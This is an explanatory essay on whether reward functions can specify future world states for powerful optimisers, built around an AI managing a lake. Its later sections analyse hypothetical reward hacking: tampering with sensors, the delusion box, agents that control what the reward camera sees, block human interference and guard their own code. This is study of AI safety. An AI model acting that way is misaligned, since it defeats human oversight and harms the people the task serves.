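# Can a Reward Function Specify a Desired Future State of the World for a Powerful Optimiser?

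## What it means for a reward to specify a future

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves at a task by trial and error. As it acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a number, the reward, and training makes behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. Engineers have written reward functions for chess programs, walking robots and vats of bacteria. In each case the reward stood in for something a person wanted, such as a won game, forward motion or a good yield of some chemical.

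A person could also use a reward function to describe the state they want the world to be in a year or fifty years from now, and give that function to a system far more capable than any human planner. Whether the function would specify the future they had in mind depends on several things that are easy to confuse: what can be expressed as a number, what the number measures, what the highest-scoring outcome looks like, and what training actually produces.

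### A lake, and the terms for describing it

Suppose a public authority puts an AI system in charge of a polluted lake. The authority tells it to make the lake clean within a year and bases its reward on readings from sensors in the water. Besides clean water, the officials have in mind living fish, working farms around the shore, and residents who still decide what happens to the lake and can decide that they dislike what the system has done to it. All of this together is the *intended state*.

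In the standard vocabulary, the AI system is the *agent* and everything outside it is the *environment*, including the water, the weather, the farms and the residents. By convention, the environment also includes the machinery that computes the reward, because the reward defines the task and the agent should not be able to change its task at will. But this is only a convention for drawing diagrams, and it does not prevent the agent from tampering with the sensors.

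The *world state* is the full condition of the world at one time, including the phosphorus in the lake bed and the farmers' bank balances. The agent receives only an *observation*, here a few dozen numbers a day from buoys, and has to build an internal state from these observations. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) writes this as an update rule in which the agent computes its new internal state from the old one, its last action and its latest observation. The person judging the agent may keep track of the situation by a different rule. A system that learns from human judgements then has to work out both what the person thinks the situation is and how the person scores situations.

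A *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions. Two histories can end with equally clear water, one because the authority rebuilt the sewage works and the other because the system drove the farmers off their land. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each situation. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) write histories as strings of observations and actions. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities that the environment yields each observation and that the policy picks each action. Choosing a reward function therefore selects a future only indirectly, by favouring some policies over others, and a policy together with an environment makes some histories likely and others rare.

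A *reward function*, more exactly, is a rule that gives a number to a state, an action, an observation or an outcome. The choice of input matters a great deal, and the lake authority has chosen sensor readings. What the agent has to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from time t onward, Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if steady rewards never stop. A reward of 1 every day for ever comes to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The choice of γ is also part of the goal. With daily steps and γ at 0.99, the reward on day 365 weighs about 2.6 per cent as much as the reward on day 1, so a small improvement in the first week can outweigh a large loss at the deadline.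 At 0.999 the figure is about 69 per cent. Someone therefore had to translate the officials' "within a year" into a number.

A *utility function* ranks outcomes by how good they are, whether or not anyone uses it in training. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences meeting a few consistency conditions correspond to a utility function. In that sense, the officials could have one over the lake's futures before they bought any sensors. But someone has to build a reward function and supply it with data. Bowling and colleagues allow for this gap in their formalism, in which the designer has a separate stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's, and sends the agent a signal that reflects the designer's preferences. For example, a resident might smell dead fish on the shore, but the buoys don't transmit that information.

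An *optimiser* is any process that searches among alternatives for one that scores highly. Training is an optimiser, since it searches among policies, and so is a trained system that compares plans before acting. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search moves from ordinary behaviour towards whatever scores highest. Under light pressure, a system with the sensor reward might adjust the sluices and time the aeration pumps a little better than the staff did. A *powerful optimiser* can find and carry out plans that score far higher than any its designers would think of, so the designers will not have considered those plans when they judged the reward.

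### A state to reach and a score to raise

A *target state* is a condition that the world either meets or does not, such as "the lake is clean". A *success measure* is a score to raise without limit, such as "the higher the clarity reading, the better". People switch between the two in everyday speech. This is mostly harmless because an ordinary manager stops when the lake looks fine.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise productivity. The owner might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This could happen even if nothing was wrong with the bottles, because the owner wanted enough bottles to sell, which is a reachable state, while the program maximised a quantity with no upper limit.

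A measure can also track too small a part of the intended state. *Side effects of 58 years of copper sulfate treatment* describes how managers of the Fairmont Lakes in Minnesota used 1.5 million kilograms of copper sulfate over that period to control algae in five lakes. The chemical killed algae almost at once, but the dead algae used up oxygen as they rotted, phosphorus came back out of the lake bed, and the algae recovered within 7 to 21 days. Fish sometimes died too. Over the decades, copper built up in the sediment, rough fish took over from game fish, and the larger water plants disappeared. The case involves people following a treatment programme, so it isn't evidence about machines, but it gives a fair idea of how far a lake with a low algae reading can be from healthy. A deadline makes this gap easier to exploit. A system whose reward depends on the reading on day 365 could dose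 the water on day 360 and receive the full reward, even though the algae would return within three weeks.

The authority could instead reward the target state, giving 1 if the lake meets a fixed standard on the last day and 0 otherwise. This gives no credit for surplus clarity, so it avoids the bottle-factory problem. Van Roy rewards chess in a similar way, assigning 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else. This captures what the player cares about, because the player values the queen only as a means to winning. But the rules of chess already define a win, whereas somebody has to define success for the lake. Even a fixed target may also leave an agent that maximises *expected* reward with more to do, because it gains a little by raising its chance of success from 99 per cent to 99.9, and a little more by raising it further.

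### Wiener's warning and Sutton's hypothesis

In an essay that began as a lecture in December 1959, Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. Van Roy still quotes the warning to students. The inability to interfere matters because Wiener worried about speed as much as about purpose. A machine may act so fast that its owners lack the information to stop it until stopping no longer helps.

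His evidence for unforeseen strategies was real but modest. After 10 to 20 hours of play, draughts programs of the time could beat the person who had programmed them. For the disasters, he relied on invented cases and stories. One is a machine trained on war games that wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival. Another is W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son.

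The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, offers a more hopeful idea. His *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy put it, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. The hypothesis is disputed. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences it holds for, while *The Reward Hypothesis is False* gives natural tasks that it does not fit. Wiener's concern would remain even if Sutton were right, because although some reward would express the factory owner's purpose, the owner could still install a different one.

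### Four conditions

A reward function specifies a future only if four conditions hold: the author's intention can be written as a reward, the reward refers to the world, the best-scoring outcome and the means used to reach it are acceptable, and the trained system pursues that outcome. Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and each failure would produce a different result.

When no reward can express an intention, the problem appears while people are writing the reward, before anyone trains a system. The officials want the residents to go on deciding about the lake. Whether the residents do so depends partly on what *would* happen if they changed their minds, and it is not obvious which number, assigned to which day, would record that. The officials never settle on a draft because they keep adding terms, or because no way of weighing fish against farm income satisfies them.

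Suppose they find the right rule but apply it to the buoys' readings. If a storm or the system itself moves the buoys into a clean inlet, the score rises while the lake stays dirty. Someone could discover this failure by rowing out to look at the lake, but not by reading only the log.

In a worse case, the boat trip confirms every reading and the water is clear, but the system has poisoned the fish along with the algae, shut the farms to stop the run-off, and fenced the residents out so that nobody stirs up the mud. The instruments work and the system has done what scores highest, so the failure appears only when someone compares the outcome, and how the system reached it, with what the officials meant. Most rewards in use are *proxy rewards*, meaning that the reward the system optimises only approximates what its author wants. Van Roy describes a harmless example from an experiment by Paul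 Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. People chose between short clips of play, and the researchers fitted a reward function to the choices. The trained policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy's explanation is that people favour clips that make progress, and the fitted reward treated a step on the way as valuable in itself.

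A reward function can also rank every outcome correctly while the system trained on it does something else. Training uses reward to adjust the policy, and a policy can earn high reward for reasons that later stop holding. Suppose green water always meant algae during training, and the system learned to run the pumps until the green was gone. If a survey team then puts a harmless green tracer dye in the lake, the pumps run at full power for days without any benefit, and the reward function correctly gives this a low score. The sign of this kind of failure is a low score alongside competent, orderly behaviour. Correcting the reward function would not help, because it contains no error.

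Fixing one of these failures may not help with another. Better sensors would have exposed the drifting buoys, but they would only have measured the water's clarity more precisely at the poisoned lake.

### Assuming that the author made no mistakes

Van Roy opens with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and so loses his food, his water and his daughter. It is easy to blame careless wording, since Midas could have asked for some exceptions. If all stories about bad wishes were like this one, better drafting might solve the whole problem.

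The *idealised reward* is a reward function assumed to score whatever it is shown exactly as its author would on full reflection. It would give clear water over dead fish a low score, even if the author never thought to mention fish. Nobody knows how to build such a function. Van Roy observes that a complex setting may have infinitely many states, too many to score one by one, and that reward functions learned from human choices often do better than hand-written ones but still let systems score well in unwanted ways. The assumption is still useful because it excludes the author's carelessness and shows which difficulties remain. If even an idealised reward would fail to secure the intended lake, more careful wording will not fix an ordinary one. But success for the idealised reward would be little evidence that a hastily written function would also succeed.

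The definition does not specify what information the reward function receives. If it receives only the buoys' readings, it scores them as the author would with no other information. If it sees only the lake on day 365, it cannot penalise what the system did on day 200. Even perfect scores do not determine what the system learns from training on them. The phrase "on full reflection" also assumes that reflection ends in one definite ranking, which is more likely for a game of chess than for a valley fifty years from now. The ranking also depends on who reflects, since the officials and the residents might each think the matter through fully and still want different outcomes for the lake.

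## Which goals a reward function can express

A short argument seems to settle the first condition at once. Take every possible history of the lake, assign 1 to those that end as the officials want and 0 to the rest, and have the system maximise the expected value of that number. A system that did this perfectly would make the intended state as likely as it could. Bowling and colleagues give a recipe for turning any such score into rewards paid step by step. If u(h) is the score of the history h so far, the reward for a further step t is the amount by which that step changes the score:

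r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

If nobody discounts these rewards, all the intermediate scores cancel when added up, and the return equals the score of the whole history.

The argument is valid, but the officials cannot use it. Before anyone can assign the ones and zeros, somebody has to sort every possible history into good and bad, including histories nobody has imagined, and the reward function was meant to supply that judgement. The method also requires a complete memory of everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent, or a bounded person watching it, may be unable to compute the reward.

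The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that the same freedom makes any behaviour count as maximising something. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the actions the agent would take after each possible history and 0 to all others. A controller that switches the lake's pumps on and off from a table of random numbers maximises its own such function, whatever happens to the water. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by the research group AI Impacts, likewise says that any observed behaviour is consistent with some utility function that rates the resulting history above every other. So knowing that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't tell us whether it has a goal in the ordinary sense, let alone whether that goal concerns the lake.

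A reward function is significantly limited in which goals it can express if it can depend on only part of the history, or if it must do more than rank one behaviour highest.

### Rewards that depend only on the present

A *Markov reward* depends on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on anything earlier. Engineers prefer such rewards because they let a system find good actions by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of later states, without tracking how the system reached its current state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks these rewards can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who receives only the reward.

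Alice's task can take three forms. She can name a set of acceptable policies. She can rank policies, perhaps marking a few as excellent and a few as disastrous and leaving the rest unranked. Or she can rank *trajectories*, histories of a fixed length, which allows instructions such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point in under twenty". A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies have different expected returns, as long as each is higher than the return of every policy outside the set.

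For each of the three forms, some tasks have no Markov reward. The main counterexample has two states and two actions. To apply it to the lake, suppose the system works alternating day and night shifts and either runs or rests the pumps in each. The water needs one shift of pumping every twenty-four hours, and the residents can tolerate the noise for one shift but not two. The acceptable policies are therefore to pump only by day or only by night. Pumping in both shifts or in neither is unacceptable.

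Now try to write the reward. It can depend on the shift and the action, so there are four numbers to choose: one each for pumping by day, resting by day, pumping by night and resting by night. Call them Dp, Dr, Np and Nr. Whatever the system does, day and night alternate, so discounting gives the day's number a fixed total weight a and the night's number a fixed total weight b. The expected returns are:

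- pump by day, rest by night: aDp + bNr
- rest by day, pump by night: aDr + bNp
- pump in both: aDp + bNp
- rest in both: aDr + bNr

The first two returns add up to aDp + aDr + bNp + bNr, and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first total would have to be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. Changing γ does not help, because it only changes a and b.

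The right action at night depends on what happened during the day, but the reward cannot depend on that. If the description of the night shift also records whether the pumps ran that day, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite of the previous shift expresses the task. So the counterexample shows a limit on what rewards can express given a particular description of the state. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples has the same cause. An agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever it is, but its state is only its position, so the reward cannot depend on whether it has changed direction.

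Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not confined to one contrived case. Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares matter little, because random sets of policies are not much like the things people want.

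In a finite environment whose workings Alice knows, she can find out whether the reward she needs exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. Her algorithm computes these weights for every acceptable policy and for every neighbouring policy, meaning one that differs from an acceptable policy in a single action. It then solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find rewards that give the acceptable policies equal expected returns and make the gap between them and their neighbours as large as possible. If the largest gap is above zero, the solution is the reward Alice needs, and otherwise no such reward exists.

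Abel and colleagues tried this on a textbook grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time. The acceptable policies were very cautious, requiring the agent to steer away from the fire when next to it and rely on slips to make progress. A learner trained on the computed reward soon matched one of these policies exactly. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the learner settled on a slightly different policy, because that reward made other policies optimal.

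Alice can't apply this test to a lake or a country. She would have to supply the acceptable policies, which again presupposes most of the judgement, and know how the environment responds to every action. The second requirement is serious because Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which environment the system will act in may therefore have no correct reward to write, even if each possible environment has one.

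### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, independent of any environment, and ask which preferences can be expressed as maximising expected summed reward. They show that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for a utility function. If only those four hold, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, as in the recipe above.

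*Completeness* requires that, for any two prospects, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This rules out having no view. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some values may have no common measure. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. An official might be unable to rank a plan that gives a lake more fish against one that gives a valley more farm income. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent official would prefer the fish plan if it offered one more fish, while an official who cannot compare the plans would still be unable to rank them. A reward function fixes a rate of exchange between fish and income even if its author has none.

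*Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which rules out cycles. Bowling and colleagues regard this as straightforward for a coherent goal, and for one person it mostly is, but a committee can violate it even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose three officials rank dredging, reed beds and chemical treatment. The first puts them in that order, the second prefers reed beds, then chemicals, then dredging, and the third prefers chemicals, then dredging, then reed beds. A majority prefers dredging to reed beds, reed beds to chemicals, and chemicals to dredging. If the authority's preferences are decided by majority vote, no utility function can represent them.

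*Independence* means that if someone prefers A to B, they still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome C. The best-known objection, which *Three Dogmas* also raises, comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain £1 million over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from each option. A defender of independence can call this a mistake, and many people do revise their answer once they see how the two pairs are related. Others keep it because they value certainty in itself.

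Limits on averages also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of another at or above zero. Suppose the first reward is farm income and the second is a water quality score. Plan A has an average income of 0.5 and an average water score of 0, while plan B has an income of 1 and a water score of −1. Only A meets the limit, so the authority prefers it. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the authority carries out its chosen plan or a third plan with income 0 and water score 1. Both mixtures meet the limit, but the one containing B has an average income of 0.5 and the one containing A only 0.25, so the authority now prefers the mixture containing B. It isn't obvious that the axiom is at fault. The averaged limit lets the authority pollute the lake if the coin lands one way because the water would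 have been especially good if it had landed the other way, and few residents would accept that reasoning.

Under *continuity*, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it isn't worth taking. Suppose a working plan is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 5, and permanently poisoning the town's drinking water is worth minus one million. A system that maximises expected reward will choose the plan as long as its chance of poisoning the town is below about five in a million, a threshold that a larger penalty lowers but can't reduce to zero.

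*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954 to work out what happens without continuity. The reward becomes a list of numbers, compared in order like the letters of words in a dictionary. With a single unacceptable outcome, two numbers are enough. The system first maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Much of the usual theory survives, including a fixed rule, with no randomising, that is best from every starting state, which constrained problems don't guarantee. But almost anything a system does to a real lake changes the risk of poisoning by some minute amount, so exact ties would hardly ever occur and the second number would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such strict priorities suit only aims that nobody would trade off,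 which may be uncommon in practice.

Bowling and colleagues introduced the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Placing the same first step before two histories may weaken a preference between them by the factor γ, but it may not reverse it. With γ at 1, a person offered two histories with equal chances must not care which one is delayed by an extra step, even if one is far better than the other. The pumping task breaks this axiom because resting at night is better after a day of pumping and worse after a day of rest. Many ordinary aims also depend on the past, such as paying the farmers compensation they are owed or keeping a promise to give them a dry field by spring. As with the pumps, the remedy is to include the relevant facts about the past in the state. If enough of the past has to be included, the state becomes the full history, which leads back to the recipe that nobody can compute.

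Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it well. This is a fair answer for someone who has consistent aims but sometimes acts against them, though it helps less when the aims themselves are incomplete or disputed.

### Several aims, risk, and what could happen

The axioms are hard to check against a particular request, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out which of three familiar kinds of task a Markov reward can express. They require the reward to put *all* policies in the right order. Almost any task would pass a looser test that only required the reward to make one chosen policy optimal, because any fixed rule that picks an action in each state can be made optimal by rewarding the system for following it. Skalse and Abate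 use the stricter test because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the order among the imperfect ones determines what people get. The looser test may be enough for a system that does find the best policy, provided someone knew in advance which policy that should be.

When a task has several aims, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can reproduce the intended order only if that order comes from adding up those rewards with fixed weights. The result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining a group's preferences. Suppose the officials care most about whichever of fish and farm income is doing worse. One plan scores 10 for fish and 0 for income, another 0 and 10, and a third 4 and 4. They want the third, but with any positive weights, one of the other two gets a higher total. A single Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities,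 or thresholds such as "meet as many of these minimum standards as possible", except in trivial cases.

A similar limit applies to *risk*. Skalse and Abate consider a policy that reliably earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so a system that maximises expected return takes it, although many people would not. Economists usually model such caution by passing the total through a curve that flattens as the total rises. Skalse and Abate proved that Markov rewards cannot do this in general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their returns differ only by a change of scale and a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

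This limit applies to rewards that build up along the way, so it matters less than it first appears for a reward that describes a future state. The result can fail in an environment where some trajectories cannot occur, and a single reward on the last day is such a case. The officials can give each final condition of the lake whatever number they like, so they can make a disaster count for far more than a triumph.

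The third kind of task is the most relevant to the lake's officials, who want residents to be able to change course. Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it concerns what could happen as well as what does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning. "It stays possible to undo this" is also a modal task. An ordinary reward scores what happens, while a modal reward also takes the environment's rules as an input, because those rules determine what is possible from each state.

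For any one environment with known rules, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same order as the modal reward. But no ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal part makes no difference. Suppose the system can drain the lake's lower basin. Draining is reversible in a valley where a spring refills the basin, but not in one where the spring has dried up. The states and actions may be identical in the two valleys, so a reward that depends only on them must be the same for draining in both.

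The officials have only one valley, so in principle a suitable reward exists. If the state includes everything, even the condition of the spring, then the state and the laws of nature determine what can happen next, and an idealised reward could take that into account. Skalse and Abate object that this is impractical, because writing such a reward means listing every state from which return is possible. That requires the detailed knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary. So the officials can express "the residents could still reverse this", but only if they have a good model of what the residents could do.

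### Once, soon, or for good

Discounting can change a goal even when the reward itself looks correct. Suppose the officials want the lake to meet the standard at least once, and have two plans that are certain to work. A chemical dose makes the lake clean on days 50 to 56, after which the algae return for good. A new sewage works makes it clean from day 200 onward, for ever. By the stated goal the plans are equally good. With γ at 0.99, they score as follows:

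| Reward | Chemical dose | Sewage works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on the first clean day, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on the first clean day, γ = 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1 on every clean day, γ = 0.99 | 4.2 | 13.5 |

With discounting, a one-off reward changes the goal from "reach the state" to "reach it soon". The system would accept a large risk of failure for speed. It would choose the dose even if the dose worked only a quarter of the time, because the expected discounted reward would be 0.61 × 0.25, or about 0.15, which is still more than the sewage works would earn. Rewarding every clean day instead changes the goal to "hold the state", and the system chooses the sewage works. If γ is 0.9, however, days after the two-hundredth add almost nothing to the total, and the system chooses the dose again.

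Removing the discount restores the original goal, but without a deadline the agent may put it off forever. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 if it ever presses a certain button and 0 if it never does. At each moment, the agent can wait without losing utility, because it can still press later. If it always reasons this way, it never presses the button and ends with 0. An undiscounted instruction to clean the lake "at some point" invites the same delay. Averaging the reward over an endless future also removes the incentive to hurry, but then a thousand years of filthy water before the clean-up would not change the score.

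A deadline works better for "at least once". The authority can add a single yes-or-no entry to the state, recording whether the lake has ever met the standard, and give a reward of 1 on day 365 if the entry is yes. The optimiser then gets no extra reward for meeting the standard sooner or for keeping the lake at that standard, and it loses the reward if it waits past the deadline.

### Richer languages for goals

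A *reward machine* makes this kind of record-keeping systematic. It divides a task into stages, moves from one stage to the next when certain events occur, and bases the reward on the current stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order in a simulated office, earning rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it finishes them. No Markov reward on the office alone can express this, because the same room should give a different reward depending on what the agent has already done. A Markov reward can express it if the state also includes the current stage.

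Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, place reward machines within a wider family of ways to write down goals. They compare a reward to a sentence, and the preferences it produces to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour is better. Other changes that look just as harmless can change this. In Abel and Ho's example, a marathon runner rewards herself for every improvement on the previous day's time but does not penalise getting slower, so her best strategy is to slow down and improve again repeatedly. At the lake, a bonus for each rise in water clarity, with no deduction for each fall, would favour letting the lake turn green at regular intervals. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such bonuses are safe in general only if every gain is cancelled by a corresponding loss.

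Abel and Ho's survey includes strict priorities, constraints, risk-sensitive goals and formulas of temporal logic, which can state that something must happen before, after or until something else. They also describe work from 2025 that writes goals as short programs that compute rewards, and other work from that year that tracks the reward accumulated so far so that an agent can aim to keep its return within a chosen range. Most of these can express more than a Markov reward can, but some are less convenient to work with. Strict priorities, for instance, do not fit dynamic programming as easily, and Abel and Ho list the computational properties of "good enough" goals as unknown.

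So the limits on Markov rewards rarely stop a designer from expressing a goal. The designer can usually add memory, use several numbers, or switch to a program, as long as the preferences are definite enough to write down. But a reward machine that moves to its next stage when "the lake is clean" still needs a signal that this has happened, and at this lake the signal comes from the buoys.

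## Whether the reward refers to the world or to what the agent sees

Suppose the authority replaces the buoys in the lake with a camera on the shore. It also finds a judge who always gives each image the score that a wise and decent person would give it after full reflection. That score is the system's reward. Alex Turner's *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) uses a judge like this to argue that a reward can fail even when nobody makes a mistake in scoring.

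Many world states produce the same image. A black image might come from a moonless night over a healthy lake or from a lens cap while the lake is dying. An image of people dying might be real or expertly faked. The judge sees only the image, so she has to give both cases the same score. The system therefore gets the same score for a picture of clear water as for clear water itself, even if the picture is easier to produce. A judge who scored whole histories of the world could tell these cases apart, because the lens cap would be part of the history.

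The judge could instead choose whatever scores would lead the system to behave well, but she would need to know what the system can do. Turner considers a reward that rises with the number of blue pixels in the image. An agent that can only turn its head will look for blue objects, while one that can get hold of a screen will show itself solid blue forever. A summary posted under his essay gives a similar case, where a robot is rewarded for having blue in view so that it will gather the blue blocks in a room. This works until the robot finds a brush and blue paint and can earn the reward by painting instead. Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, and that nobody can judge the function alone. The lake's lower basin showed a similar dependence, since whether draining it was reversible depended on the valley.

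Turner says the claim doesn't apply if the agent sees the full state of a finite, deterministic world. Richer observations would probably ease the problem too, though scoring the last few images together doesn't help much. Turner adds that scoring long stretches of behaviour instead of single images makes more kinds of behaviour attainable.

He no longer endorses the essay and now thinks it was a mistake to treat rewards as specifying goals, because in training a reward acts more like a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the system. He argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world. His change of mind is about the fourth condition, what training produces. The judge's problem remains for any system that searches for the highest-scoring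 future.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what several idealised agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They based the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent gives it and can replace the inputs coming from the world. At first it passes everything through unchanged.

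An agent that maximises reward will program the box to report the highest reward, 1, at every step. It does so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth more than P. Working honestly is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore switches no later than when

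P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 71 per cent if honest work on the lake earns 0.6 on average and about 56 per cent if it earns 0.2, so a harder task lowers the threshold at which the box becomes attractive.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward does not help if the goal is a condition on its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent programs the box to output the shortest string of observations that counts as success. An agent that maximises correct predictions uses the box to make its inputs trivially predictable. Only an agent that maximises its knowledge of the environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world outside from inputs it wrote itself. The lake authority would have little use for that agent, which can learn as much from a dirty lake as from a clean one.

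The reward maximiser can replace only the reward and let all other information through, so it stays as capable as before. In a further set-up, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and the agent keeps its perfect reward as long as its code survives. Under some simplifying conditions, its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. In the lake example, such a system would guard its servers carefully and do nothing for the water.

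Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and they assume the agent has already learned that the box probably exists. They don't explain why an agent that has always earned its reward honestly would come to treat the reward as separate from the work.

### Would an advanced agent interfere with its reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, which removes every difficulty in defining the goal. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

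Everything the agent has experienced fits both the *distal* hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis, that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them against each other by holding a paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and stopping anyone from interfering. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reviewed a similar incentive in 2021 for idealised learners such as AIXI.

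The 2022 argument rests on six assumptions. Michael Cohen defended them in the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea) and the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

The agent must first be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from. Critics reply that an agent could form the right hypothesis and not act on it, as a monk may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it. An agent that has learned to win at chess may also collect a lot of reward without thinking about reward. Cohen answers with an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out in the first few rounds of each game what earns points, and then pursue that. The example shows that a versatile agent needs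 the ability to investigate rewards. It is weaker evidence that the agent would use that ability in order to replace a goal it already has.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, so that it runs a test when the benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the downsides of testing. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates this condition because it avoids actions whose effects it can't predict confidently. Systems trained to stay close to human behaviour may violate it too, though he expects developers to relax that constraint as systems become better than people.

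The third assumption is that the agent has no strong initial bias against the proximal hypothesis. Chess is an exception, because "I win, so I get a reward" is a far simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and a memory cell holding the score. A lake controller that knows only twelve readings and eight pumps might have the same bias, but one that also reads the maintenance manuals already has the buoys in its model. The interviewers asked whether training could teach the agent that paper in front of the camera doesn't count. Cohen replied that the correction would reach the agent through some other signal, such as a button, and the proximal hypothesis would become "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". He does think that making that hypothesis ever more complicated deserves research.

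The test must also take up little of the time the agent cares about. For a *myopic* agent, which considers only the next few rewards, even a short experiment takes up much of that time. Cohen later noticed that the test must be possible in the first place. If an agent has stopped receiving rewards and knows it, no experiment can tell the hypotheses apart, and its best plan is to serve both in proportion to their probability. It would put a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera and guard the paper, but it would also try to improve the world. This outcome is odd but much better than only guarding the paper.

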